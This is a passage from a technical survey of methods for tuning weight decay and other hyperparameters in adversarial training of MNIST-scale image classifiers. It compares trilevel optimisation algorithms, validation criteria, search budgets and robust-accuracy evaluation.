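A describes how a step depends on the previous value, B how it depends directly on λ, and C how an attack step depends on the weights.

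A small chain adapted from one of their test problems shows the effect of stopping early. The middle level minimises ½(y − x)² over y, and the bottom level minimises ½(z − y)² over z, so the exact solutions are y = x and z = y. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.5, two steps at each level give y = 0.75x and z = 0.75y = 0.5625x. If the top level's target is z = 1, its solution is then x ≈ 1.78 instead of 1. With ten steps at each level, the solution is about 1.002.

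Sato and colleagues extend the two-level convergence result from the previous section. Under similar conditions, including a unique solution to every lower problem, the best λ for the unrolled problem approaches a best λ for the original as T₂ and T₃ grow. They also show that for fixed T₂ and T₃, if the relevant derivatives are bounded and Lipschitz (unable to change arbitrarily fast), the smallest gradient norm over t steps on λ is O(1/√t).

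These two results leave a gap because one concerns the best λ for the unrolled problem, while the other guarantees only a stationary λ. *Provably Convergent Federated Trilevel Learning* also criticises earlier three-level methods for having only asymptotic guarantees. This criticism is fair for T₂ and T₃, for which there is no convergence rate, but not for the steps on λ.

The running time multiplies across levels because every weight step contains a new attack. For example, 10,000 weight steps with 40 attack steps each require 400,000 attack steps in total, about as many as ordinary adversarial training. Forward mode also tracks how the attack changes with each weight, so with a million weights the product rises to 4 × 10¹¹. Sato and colleagues suggest a reverse-mode version may be possible but leave it to future work.

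A deep classifier does not meet the uniqueness condition. The O(1/√t) result does not require uniqueness, so it could apply to a network with smooth units. But it assumes plain gradient steps without constraints at the lower levels, which rules out PGD's sign steps and its projection onto the budget. The developer would have to replace the budget with a penalty on the perturbation.

### Estimating gradients through both lower levels

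*A stochastic gradient method for trilevel optimization* differentiates the conditions for a minimum instead of the steps, and works with random batches of data. Its algorithm, TSG, runs three nested loops:

1. Take K stochastic gradient steps on δ.
2. Estimate the learner's gradient, including the attack's response, and take one step on w.
3. Repeat these two steps J times, then take K more steps on δ.
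4. Estimate the derivative with respect to λ and take one step.
5. Repeat the whole cycle I times, starting each loop from the latest values.

Let f₂ be the learner's objective and f₃ the attacker's, written so that the attacker minimises it. Let f̄(λ, w) be the value of f₂ after the attacker has responded. Its gradient is

∇_w f̄ = ∇_w f₂ − ∇²_wδ f₃ (∇²_δδ f₃)⁻¹ ∇_δ f₂

The same argument, applied once more, removes the learner's level. For a clean validation loss, which depends only on w, the result is

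dL_val/dλ = −∇L_val(w)ᵀ (∇²_ww f̄)⁻¹ ∇²_wλ f̄

This is the implicit formula from the previous section, with the attack's response included in the curvature.

Computing that curvature requires differentiating ∇_w f̄, which already contains second derivatives of f₃, so third derivatives appear. If the attacker and the learner have exactly opposite objectives, ∇_δ f₂ is zero at the best attack and the terms with third derivatives vanish. These terms remain in the published tuning problem because only the attacker's objective penalises the perturbation.

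Two practical variants avoid forming these derivatives. TSG-N-FD solves the linear systems by conjugate gradient and estimates Hessian-vector products from differences between gradients. TSG-AD uses a truncated Neumann series and automatic differentiation. In the printed formulas, both keep δ fixed while measuring the curvature of f̄ in w. This introduces no error if the objectives are opposite, since the correction in ∇_w f̄ already accounts for the attack. Otherwise, the error can be large. In the one-weight model with loss ½(w(1 + δ) − 1)², suppose that only the attacker's objective includes a penalty of δ². At w = 0.9 the true curvature is about 1.36, but holding δ fixed gives about 0.86, so the method would overestimate how strongly the weight responds to λ.

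The convergence theorem allows for approximate solutions, approximate linear algebra and noisy derivatives, provided the step sizes are small and the bottom level is solved accurately enough. With J and K large enough, the average squared gradient over I steps on λ is O(J/√I). Choosing the step sizes with more knowledge of the problem improves this to O(1/√I).

K must grow in proportion to J³I, or J⁴I for the better rate, because an error in the attack biases every weight step, and those errors then bias the step on λ. If the unknown constants were all 1, then J = 5 and I = 100 would require K = 12,500, or 7.5 million attack steps in total. The experiments used a rule that needed less computation. It added a weight step or an attack step whenever progress at the level above slowed down.

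The theorem also requires f₃ to be strongly convex in δ for every w, and f̄ to be strongly convex in w. For a linear classifier with logistic loss, a penalty of c‖δ‖² ensures the condition on δ if c exceeds ‖w‖²/8, so for a fixed c the condition holds only while ‖w‖² stays below 8c. The published regression problem violates this condition for larger weights, and the attacker's objective then has no maximum, as shown earlier. The condition on w is easier to meet for linear models with opposite objectives, because a maximum of convex functions is convex and a positive λ makes it strongly convex. It fails for deep networks. The theorem also excludes a hard budget, because it allows no constraints at either lower level.

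### Penalising the duality gap

Shen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, avoid second derivatives altogether. They treat the learner and the attacker as a single min-max problem with objective g(λ, w, δ), which here is the loss on the attacked training images plus the weight penalty. Two functions measure how well each side is doing:

p(λ, w) = max over δ′ of g(λ, w, δ′)

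d(λ, δ) = min over w′ of g(λ, w′, δ)

The value p is the worst loss that the weights w can suffer, and d is the best loss that any weights could achieve against the fixed perturbations δ. The difference p − d is the duality gap. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when w and δ are best responses to each other, which makes them a saddle point. The method adds the gap to the validation loss:

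minimise over λ, w and δ: L_val(w) + ρ[p(λ, w) − d(λ, δ)]

Writing out p and d introduces a second set of weights w′ and a second set of perturbations δ′, both of which try to make the gap as large as possible. The result is one large min-max problem that needs only first derivatives, much as SiPBA compared two sets of weights. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set ρ = 1/τ, and find w and δ with a small gap for some starting λ.
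2. Add a quadratic term that keeps λ, w and δ near their latest values, and a much weaker one that keeps w′ and δ′ near their starting values.
3. Solve the resulting problem approximately. It now has a unique saddle point.
4. Repeat until λ, w and δ barely move.

With exact gradients, the algorithm needs τ⁻⁴ gradient evaluations, up to constants and logarithms, to reach a point where the first-order conditions hold to within τ and the gap is at most τ. With gradients from random batches, the bound is τ⁻⁹, and the algorithm is guaranteed only to get near such a point. Halving τ multiplies the first bound by 16 and the second by 512. Stronger curvature conditions on the lower level reduce the bounds to as little as τ⁻³ and τ⁻⁷.

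Unlike TSG, this method allows hard limits on the variables and several equally good solutions, but it requires g to be convex in w and concave in δ. In the one-weight model with a budget of 0.1 and the penalty (λ/2)w², the loss is convex in δ, not concave. At λ = 0 the smallest possible gap is 0.005, because a learner who moves second can always reach zero loss. The gap stays positive until λ reaches 0.09. Requiring a zero gap would therefore rule out every λ below 0.09, even though adversarial training has a clear solution, w = 1, at each of these values. This does no harm here because w is also 1 at λ = 0.09, but the solution may not stay the same in a larger model.

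Linear image classifiers fail the condition for the same reason, since cross-entropy is convex in the pixels. Deep networks fail it in the weights as well. Finding d would then require training a second network to its global minimum on fixed perturbations, and nobody can certify that training has reached that minimum.

Later in 2026, Shen and colleagues applied the algorithm in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, the work on group-specific radii described earlier. The adversary in their lower level chooses group weights, not pixels. It maximises

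Σ q_g L_g(w) − (η/2)‖q − 1/G‖²

where L_g is the training loss of group g, the weights q_g add up to 1, and G is the number of groups. The tuner chooses η, which controls how far q may move from equal weights. This objective is concave in q, and it is convex in w because only the network's last linear layer is at the lower level.

The version with radii also perturbs each image's internal representation, which would break the concavity, so Shen and colleagues replace that inner attack with a convex expression before they apply the algorithm. The expression is exact for two classes with logistic or hinge loss (a piecewise linear loss), but it is only an upper bound for more classes with cross-entropy. A developer with a linear two-class image classifier can use the same approach to remove the attacker's level, because the worst-case logistic loss under a per-pixel budget has the exact formula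 given earlier if we ignore the pixel limits at 0 and 1.

### Cutting planes

The fourth family comes from distributed training, where several machines, called workers, keep their own data and exchange variables with a coordinator. Nested problems are hard to divide among workers, so these methods replace the lower levels with inequalities called cuts.

A cut is an inequality that every allowed point satisfies but some forbidden points do not. Suppose a variable v should equal 1, and we allow a squared error of (v − 1)² ≤ 0.01. At v = 2, the function h(v) = (v − 1)² has value 1 and slope 2. Because h is convex, it never falls below its tangents, so every allowed v satisfies 1 + 2(v − 2) ≤ 0.01, or v ≤ 1.505. A second cut, from the tangent at v = 1.505, lowers the limit to about 1.262, and further cuts bring it closer to the true limit of 1.1.

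In the three-level problem, h is the squared distance between a variable and the solution of its own lower problem. The first layer of cuts describes the attacker's response. The method adds these cuts to the learner's problem, then builds a second layer around the learner's response. The result is a single-level problem in which λ, w and δ can all vary, subject to the second layer of cuts.

The lower levels thus become the soft constraints mentioned earlier, each with a set tolerance. The response is only an estimate from a limited number of gradient steps or communication rounds. This suits neural networks, since nobody trains them to an exact minimum.

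AFTO, the method in *Provably Convergent Federated Trilevel Learning*, extends cuts to some non-convex functions. It assumes that, for some μ, adding (μ/2)‖v‖² to h makes it convex. To keep the cuts linear, it loosens each one by the constant μ(α + ‖v̂‖²), where v̂ is the point at which it makes the cut and α is a bound on ‖v‖². This can make a cut useless. If we know only that μ = 2 is safe in the example above and that |v| ≤ 3, the cut at v = 2 becomes v ≤ 14.5, which excludes no value in that range.

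AFTO is asynchronous, so the coordinator updates its variables as soon as a chosen number of workers have replied. AFTO needs O(1/τ²) iterations to bring the squared gradient below τ, if the variables stay bounded and the gradients are Lipschitz.

Jiao, Yang and Huang (2026), in *Federated Soft Poly-Level Learning Over a Distributed Network with Guaranteed Convergence*, use curved cuts in their method, FPLL:

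h(v̂) + ∇h(v̂) · (v − v̂) ≤ (L/2)‖v − v̂‖² + tolerance

L limits how fast the gradient of h can change. The extra room is zero at v̂, so the cut excludes v̂ whenever v̂ violates the constraint. In the example, with L = 2, the cut excludes every v between about 1.59 and 4.41. It is much tighter than AFTO's cut with the same constant, although the tangent is tighter still when h is known to be convex.

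FPLL handles any number of levels and lets each worker keep a separate validation loss. It looks for a Pareto stationary point, where no small step lowers all these losses at once. It needs at most O(1/τ) iterations to bring the corresponding squared gradient below τ, compared with O(1/τ²) for AFTO. FPLL stops adding cuts after a set number of iterations and turns the remaining ones into a smooth penalty, so it can reach the 1/τ rate that is usual for gradient descent on a fixed smooth function.

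DTZO, the method that Jiao and colleagues tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, is meant for models whose gradients are unavailable. It draws a random direction u and a small number s, and estimates the gradient of h as

G = [h(v̂ + su) − h(v̂)]/s × u

DTZO uses G in a curved cut, with a margin for the error. It updates the variables using random differences in the top-level objective and penalises violations of the cuts.

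One random direction gives little information about a gradient with many components, so the bounds on iterations grow quickly with the number of variables. DTZO needs at most on the order of (d₁⁶ + d₂⁶ + d₃⁶)/τ² iterations to bring the squared gradient below τ, where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the numbers of variables at the three levels. Doubling all three multiplies this bound by 64. Even a linear MNIST classifier has 7,850 weights, and the sixth power of that is about 2 × 10²³. DTZO may need far fewer iterations in practice, but the theorem gives no practical assurance at that size. Jiao and colleagues point out that dependence on dimension is common in such methods, and that a distributed two-level method has a bound proportional to d⁸.

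The extra room in each cut also grows with the cube of the number of variables times s². For a million variables, s would have to be around 10⁻⁹ to keep this term moderate, which is too small for the single-precision arithmetic common in training.

Another problem with the printed cut is that its extra room covers the average error of G but not the randomness of a single draw, so the cut can remove a correct solution. For example, if h(a, b) = (a − b)², then a = b is allowed and L = 4. At (1, 0), the direction (2, 1) gives G ≈ (4, 2). The left side of the cut at the allowed point (1, 1) is then 3, while the right side is 2.5 plus two terms that can be made very small, so the cut removes that point. Averaging G over many directions would make this less likely. A developer who owns the classifier can avoid the problem by using gradients, and Jiao and colleagues explain how to substitute them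 at any level where they are available.

In all three cutting-plane methods, the weights are free variables in the final problem, and the objective is validation loss. Until the first cuts appear, or if the cuts are loose, the algorithm can fit the weights directly to the validation images. λ and the attack then have little influence, and a low validation loss is not evidence that the chosen λ is good. A developer should retrain the network on the training images with that λ before judging it.

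### How the guarantees compare

In this table, τ is the size of the gradient, so the exponents for the cutting-plane methods are twice those above. The entries leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and the TSG entry is for fixed J.

| Method | What the guarantee concerns | Main conditions | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested unrolling | the unrolled problem | bounded, Lipschitz derivatives | τ⁻² steps on λ |
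| TSG | the original problem | strongly convex lower levels without constraints | τ⁻⁴ steps on λ and τ⁻⁸ attack steps |
| Duality-gap penalty | the original problem, with a small gap | convex in w, concave in δ | τ⁻⁴ gradient evaluations, or τ⁻⁹ with random batches |
| AFTO | the problem with linear cuts | bounded variables, weakly convex h | τ⁻⁴ iterations |
| DTZO | the penalised problem with random cuts | bounded variables, smooth objective | d⁶τ⁻⁴ iterations |
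| FPLL | the penalised problem with curved cuts | bounded variables, smooth objective | τ⁻² iterations |

The exponents in the convergence rates cannot be used to rank the methods, because one step on λ may contain millions of attack steps. The fast rates are also for substitute problems. TSG and the duality-gap penalty have guarantees for the original problem, but only under conditions that deep classifiers violate. The cutting-plane methods do not require convex networks, and their conditions are at least plausible for networks with smooth units and bounded weights. However, their theorems do not limit how far the weights may be from those that adversarial training would produce.

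### One step per level

A much simpler procedure keeps all three levels moving together:

1. Take one attack step on the current batch of training images.
2. Take one step on the weights: w⁺ = w − α(g + λw), where g is the gradient of the loss on the attacked images.
3. Update λ with the derivative of validation loss through that single step: λ ← λ + βα w · ∇L_val(w⁺), without letting λ fall below zero.

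Here α and β are step sizes. Each round takes about three forward-backward passes per image if the training and validation batches are the same size. A single training run yields a value of λ. The shortcut has precedent in two-level searches for network designs, which use the result of a single gradient step in place of the trained weights, as Jiao and colleagues note.

Alternation gives up the convergence guarantees, and even when every variable converges, λ can be wrong. Suppose the training loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + 0.05(w₂ − 1)², the penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², and the validation loss is ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)². The best λ is about 0.090. Alternation stops where w · ∇L_val = 0, at λ ≈ 0.067, where the validation loss is about 80% higher. This is the truncation error described in the previous section, and it arises here because the training loss is much flatter along w₂ than along w₁. Sato and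 colleagues found that one step per lower level was enough in their copying problem, but the curvature there is the same in every direction.

The signal is also misleading early in training. Weights that start small usually need to grow, so a lower λ improves validation loss at first, regardless of which λ is best in the end. Updating λ only after the weights have roughly settled reduces this problem. Running several attack steps per round lowers the risk of catastrophic overfitting, but each extra step requires another pass.

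## Choosing the validation criterion and the search method

The algorithms in the last two sections all require the developer to choose a validation objective first. The selected λ can depend on both that objective and the length of training. A developer tuning only one or two hyperparameters may do better with a simple search than with hypergradients.

### Four criteria that pick four models

The published versions of the joint problem select λ by clean validation loss. A developer could instead use robust validation loss, a weighted sum of the two losses, or the highest robust accuracy among models whose clean accuracy is above a set minimum. This table uses invented numbers to show how these criteria can lead to different choices of λ.

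| λ (invented) | Clean loss | Robust loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.040 | 0.42 | 98.9% | 88.0% |
| 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.36 | 98.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.33 | 98.2% | 91.0% |
| 0.003 | 0.120 | 0.31 | 96.9% | 90.6% |

Clean loss is lowest at λ = 0.0001, and robust loss is lowest at λ = 0.003. The unweighted sum of the two losses is lowest at λ = 0.001, where it is 0.40. Among the values of λ that give a clean accuracy of at least 98.5%, λ = 0.0003 gives the highest robust accuracy.

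The selected value also depends on the weights in the sum, and falls from 0.001 to 0.0003 when clean loss gets three quarters of the weight. A minimum clean accuracy is easier to set than a weight, because a developer can often say how much clean accuracy an application can lose. But accuracy has no useful gradient, so a hypergradient method needs a smooth loss instead.

Selecting by robust loss gives an odd result here, because it picks λ = 0.003 even though λ = 0.001 has better clean and robust accuracy. Cross-entropy depends on how confident the classifier is, so it can improve while accuracy gets worse. One way to avoid fixing a weight in advance is to compute the Pareto front, which is the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) searches for such a front when tuning against two kinds of attacker. In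 the invented table, the front for the two accuracies contains every λ except 0.003.

A more basic problem with clean loss is that it may hardly respond to λ. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 against PGD at 8/255 with three values of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
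| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

A developer who selected by clean accuracy would choose 0.0002, gaining 0.07 points of clean accuracy but losing 4.5 points under PGD. In a network twice as wide, 0.0005 was best on all three measures, so selecting by clean accuracy does sometimes find the right value.

The effect is milder on MNIST. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) added a different regulariser to adversarial training. One term makes each layer's output depend less on the input, another makes it depend more on the label, and each term has its own strength. Of the 11 pairs of strengths reported, nine gave clean accuracies between 98.90% and 98.96%, a spread of six images in 10,000. Accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 90.56% to 91.43%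 across the same nine. The most robust of the 11 pairs, at 91.57%, had the lowest clean accuracy, 98.66%. Choosing the pair with the highest clean accuracy would have lost only 0.15 points of robustness, but differences of a few images in clean accuracy are too small to rely on.

If the attacker's budget is unknown, robust accuracy at a single ε may be too narrow a target. Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, held back 5,000 MNIST training images and chose settings by the area under the robustness curve:

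(1/ε_max) ∫ acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

where acc(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε. The largest budget, ε_max, affects the result a great deal. Khoury's best MNIST classifier had an area of 0.66, although its accuracy was still 91.5% at its training budget of 0.3. Accuracy falls as the budget grows, so only budgets above 0.3 can have pulled the area down that far. The criterion therefore gave a lot of weight to attacks that the training never prepared for.

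Every robust criterion also depends on the attack used to compute it. Pang and colleagues tried ending the training attack early on some images. In one version, clean accuracy rose by 3.2 points, while robust accuracy fell by 0.7 points under ten-step PGD and by 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Measuring with PGD alone would have understated the loss of robustness. A sensible compromise is to search with PGD, then run a stronger attack on the validation images for the few best candidates.

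### Stopping time is a hyperparameter

Robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robustness during long training, makes the number of epochs part of the tuning problem. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and colleagues (2020) trained a network against perturbations of 8/255 and cut the learning rate (the step size for the weights) at epochs 100 and 150. The error under ten-step PGD rose from 43.2% shortly after the first cut to 51.4% by the end of training. The robust training loss keeps falling during robust overfitting, so monitoring it does not reveal the problem. Pang and colleagues recount that, in later benchmarks, stopping PGD training early matched the gains from almost all the proposed improvements to it.

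The best stopping time depends on λ. Pang and colleagues found that networks with weaker weight decay learned faster at first and began to overfit sooner. If every run has the same number of epochs, a short schedule may favour a small λ, and a long one may favour a large λ partly because the other networks have already passed their best. A fairer comparison works like this:

1. Train with each λ and measure robust accuracy on the validation images after every epoch.
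2. For each λ, keep the weights from the best epoch.
3. Compare the values of λ using those weights.

Measuring robust accuracy on the validation set after every epoch adds computation. With 50,000 training images, an epoch of PGD-7 training needs 400,000 forward-backward passes. Attacking 10,000 validation images with ten-step PGD adds 100,000 passes, or 25%. Attacking only 2,000 images reduces this to 5%, but raises the standard error from about 0.3 to about 0.7 percentage points when robust accuracy is near 90%.

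Stronger weight decay improves robustness as well as postponing overfitting. When Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate before overfitting began, a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave better robustness than 0.0001 or 0.0002. Early stopping also doesn't replace weight averaging, which produced the six-point gain in Pan and Yao's benchmark even with early stopping. These measurements are all from CIFAR-10, and a small network on MNIST may overfit less.

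### Which settings matter

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the attack's perturbation budget during training and the share of each batch it perturbed. They trained a LeNet on MNIST and a 32-layer network on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They tried 50 combinations on each dataset and ran each one ten times. The test attack was always PGD with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN. Tuning the training budget is safe in this design because lowering it does not weaken the test attack.

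Duesterwald and colleagues plotted accuracy as a surface over the two settings, fitting smooth curves through 50 measured points. Clean accuracy tended to fall as either setting increased. Robust accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply when both were high. On MNIST, the drop came when the attacker perturbed every image with a budget of 0.3 or more, which they attributed to the network's small size. The SVHN surface had several peaks and valleys. Some of the finer detail may come from the curve fitting, but the best region was clearly in a different place for each dataset.

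They then searched for the most robust model, with and without a limit on how much clean accuracy it could lose relative to ordinary training. The table shows what a grid search found after 50 runs.

| Dataset and limit | Share perturbed | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no limit | 86% | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, 1.6 points | 49% | 0.22 | 98.01% | 92.7% |
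| SVHN, no limit | 48% | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN, 14 points | 22% | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the limit raised clean accuracy by almost 15 points and lowered robustness by less than two. On MNIST, the most robust model was trained with a budget well above the 0.3 used in the test. Ordinary training scored 99.8% on MNIST, which put the floor at 98.2%, and the model chosen under the limit fell just short, with 98.01% on the test images. It presumably met the floor on the validation images, so a developer with a strict requirement should set the floor slightly above that requirement.

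Duesterwald and colleagues did not vary weight decay. The most direct evidence on it comes from experiments by Pang and colleagues, who list 21 earlier methods that all used a value of 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. The choice among these values can change robust accuracy by seven points, so some published gains may come more from weight decay than from the method. The best value also depends on the rest of the training setup. Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.8 points for TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The gain was only 1.1 and 1.4 points for two fast methods that trained for 15 and 24 epochs, perhaps because short runs have less time to overfit. Networks with certain activation functions, such as tanh, needed a weight decay ten times smaller and did much worse at 0.0005.

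The optimiser matters about as much. When Pang and colleagues switched from gradient descent with momentum to Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 53.58% to 48.87%. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Khoury measured 91.5% with plain stochastic gradient descent and 83.5% with Adagrad, another adaptive method. Pang and colleagues also found that starting with a low learning rate and raising it over the first 10 to 20 epochs made almost no difference.

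*Tuning for Two Adversaries* looks at attackers who can query the classifier but cannot compute its gradients. Raising the learning rate or weight decay, or lowering the momentum or batch size, improved robustness to their attacks. Weight decay had little effect on ensembles of networks, where robust accuracy stayed between 36% and 42% for values up to 0.008. Robust accuracy varied more, from 32% to 46%, in a distributed system whose models did not each have access to all the data. An attacker with gradients is stronger, so these results are only a rough guide to tuning against PGD.

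Many developers train on clean images first and switch to adversarial training later. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) examined whether the two phases need different settings. The study trained networks on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in 19,208 configurations, using about 50,000 GPU hours. Allowing a separate learning rate, momentum and batch size in each phase increased the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560.

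They report reductions of up to 80% in clean error and 43% in adversarial error, but those comparisons include runs whose first phase had poor settings. On average, the best separate configuration had 9% lower clean error and 5% lower adversarial error than the best shared one. These are relative figures, so a 5% reduction takes an adversarial error of 50% to 47.5%. The separate configurations include all the shared ones, so their best measured error could not have been higher. In the ten cases with the largest gains, the adversarial phase used lower learning rates and smaller batches. Weight decay was not among the settings, so whether λ should differ between the phases is an open question.

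### Searching without hypergradients

Grid search trains a model at every point of a regular grid. For one λ, if ten values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.01, each is about 2.2 times the previous one, which is fine enough to separate the values that Pang and colleagues compared. If the best value is at either end, the grid should be extended.

Random search draws each combination of hyperparameters at random. With two or more hyperparameters, it tests more values of each than grid search does in the same number of runs. For two hyperparameters, 25 runs test five values of each on a five-by-five grid and 25 values of each in a random search. Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next combination.

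Duesterwald and colleagues compared grid search, random search and a Bayesian method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, on their two settings. The estimator generally found good combinations in the fewest runs, except at the very start, when random search did best. Grid search was erratic because a slightly larger grid can miss the good points of a smaller one. After about 50 runs all three were close to their best results, so the choice of method matters most when a developer can do only a few dozen runs.

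Early-discarding methods save computation by abandoning poor runs. For example, a developer could train nine values of λ for 10 epochs, continue the best three to epoch 30, and continue the best one to epoch 90. This takes 210 epochs instead of 810. HyperBand is a popular method of this type.

Early discarding is particularly risky for λ because networks with weak weight decay learn faster at first. A ranking after 10 epochs is therefore likely to favour small values, and the search may drop the λ that would have been best at the end. Training more candidates past the first learning-rate cut reduces this risk but saves less compute.

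Training with a weaker attack can also shorten the search. Mendes and colleagues report that results from faster forms of adversarial training correlate strongly with results from PGD training. They extended taKG, a Bayesian method that can already shorten runs, so that it could also choose a faster attack. The extension made the search up to 2.1 times faster, and the extended method was up to 3.7 times faster than methods such as HyperBand. The fastest attack they considered was FGSM, so a developer who uses it to tune λ should ignore any run that ends in catastrophic overfitting.

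### A budget for one λ

Suppose a developer tests ten values of λ with PGD-7, using three random seeds for each. PGD-7 training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, so the search takes about as much computation as 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 ordinary runs. If an ordinary run takes five minutes, the search takes about 20 hours on one machine, plus the time for validation attacks.

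A first pass with one seed per value takes the equivalent of 80 runs. Two more seeds for the best three values take another 48, for a total of 128, about half the original budget. If FGSM is reliable enough for the first pass, that pass takes only 20, and three seeds of PGD-7 for each of the best three values take 72, for a total of 92.

Three seeds are enough to detect large effects. Wang and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.2 points between runs. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.16 points. The gaps that Pang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 are much larger than this, but many of the gaps between neighbouring settings on MNIST are not.

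Hypergradients save little compute here. Ten updates of λ, each after a full PGD-7 run, also take the equivalent of 80 ordinary runs for a single seed, not counting the computation of the hypergradients themselves. The updates must run one after another, whereas grid runs can go in parallel. A grid also shows the whole curve, including any plateau where the hypergradient would be zero, and it works with accuracy floors. Starting each run from the previous weights would greatly reduce the compute per update, but the result could then depend on the earlier values of λ.

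The practical choice of search method depends on the number of hyperparameters. With ten values per hyperparameter, three seeds and PGD-7, a grid search takes as much compute as 2,400 ordinary training runs for two hyperparameters and 24,000 for three. Random or Bayesian search is the practical choice for a handful, such as one λ per layer of a small network. *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of gradient-free search at about 20 hyperparameters, which is a rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold. Gradient-based search is the only realistic option when every weight has its own penalty.

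### Overfitting to the validation set

A search over many models tends to favour those that scored well on the validation images by chance. Suppose ten models are equally robust, and the measured accuracy of each has an independent standard error of 0.3 points. The highest-scoring one will look about 0.5 points better than it is. Using the same images for every model reduces this effect, because an unusually hard image lowers all their scores. Choosing the stopping epoch on the same images increases the effect.

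With one λ the harm is usually small. With thousands of hyperparameters, the tuner can fit the validation images almost as closely as ordinary training fits the training images. Zhou and colleagues studied this by splitting the error of a hypergradient into bias and variance. Bias comes from approximations such as stopping training early. Variance comes from the particular images that ended up in the training and validation sets. For unrolling, they bound the variance by

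2M² [(1 + L/μ)²/m_train + 1/m_val]

where m_train and m_val are the numbers of training and validation images, M limits the size of the gradients, L limits how fast they change, and μ is the smallest curvature of the training loss. The number of training steps does not appear, so a more exact solution of the learner's problem does not reduce this error.

With 8,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and L = μ = 1, the two sets contribute equally to the bound. If μ falls to 0.1, the training images contribute about 30 times as much, so collecting more validation images barely lowers the bound. A squared-weight penalty increases μ, so the bound suggests that hypergradients are noisiest where regularisation is weak. The theory assumes a strongly convex training loss, so it does not cover deep networks.

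Zhou and colleagues propose averaging hypergradients over several random splits of the data. In theory, using U splits divides the variance bound by U, but the proof assumes that the splits are independent. Splits of one dataset share most of their images, so averaging cannot remove errors that come from the dataset itself. Zhou and colleagues recommend five or ten splits, and found that using a very large number made test loss worse.

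Their faster version trains one copy of the model per split, updates the hyperparameters after every training step, and trains a final model alongside these copies. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they gave every weight its own penalty. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 validation images, with no attacker. The table compares its test accuracy with that of standard unrolling on one split.

| Dataset and model | Unrolling, one split | Online method, five splits |
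|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear | 87.15% | 90.73% |
| MNIST, neural network | 87.49% | 93.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear | 79.23% | 84.26% |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 79.23% | 85.03% |

Lower variance may explain only part of these gains. Unrolling restarts the model from the same initial weights before every hyperparameter update, while the online method trains one model throughout, so the final models may differ in how long they trained.

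Some of the smaller experiments are more informative about overfitting. On a heart disease dataset with 100 examples for fitting and tuning, a support vector machine with a single penalty λ scored 86.86% using unrolling with 128 training steps. With a separate penalty for each weight, it scored 82.00% with 64 steps, 79.41% with 128 and 71.18% with 256. Following the training process more closely lowered the score, as one would expect if the tuner was fitting chance patterns in a small validation set.

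Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *On the Stability and Generalization of First-order Bilevel Minimax Optimization*, analyse problems structured like joint tuning, with a min-max problem at the lower level. They bound the gap between validation loss and expected loss on new data by analysing how much the result changes when one validation example is replaced. For an algorithm that takes one step per level in each round, with step sizes that shrink quickly enough, the bound after T rounds with m_val validation examples is proportional to T/m_val. Doubling the number of rounds therefore requires twice as many validation images to keep the bound the same, which is a reason to stop the tuner early as well as the learner.

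For algorithms that run T outer steps with K inner steps each, the bound grows at least as fast as (√3)ᵀ T K^(T+1)/m_val. At the default settings in the paper's experiment (T = 50, K = 300 and 2,000 validation examples), this exceeds 10¹³⁰ before constants, which is too large to be a useful estimate of the actual gap. In the experiment, too many inner or outer steps raised test error while validation error fell, which supports the general warning. However, the experiment used an image generator trained on frames of Charlie Chaplin, not a classifier under attack.

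A developer tuning one λ can get some of the benefit of several splits without extra training runs. The budget above already includes three runs for each λ, and each can use a different random split into training and validation images as well as a different seed. All values of λ should share the same three splits, so that none is scored on an easier validation set.

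## Measuring robust accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Once tuning is over, the developer measures the trained network on the 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy takes one pass over them. Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation of each image, so the developer has to attack the network as hard as possible. A reasonable procedure is:

1. State the norm, the budget ε and the pixel scale, for example "ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, pixels from 0 to 1".
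2. Classify the unaltered test images, and count every error as a failure.
3. Attack the remaining images with PGD, using 100 steps and several random starts.
4. Run AutoAttack on the images that survive.
5. Run a gradient-free attack for longer than AutoAttack does.
6. Count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed, and divide by the total number of test images.

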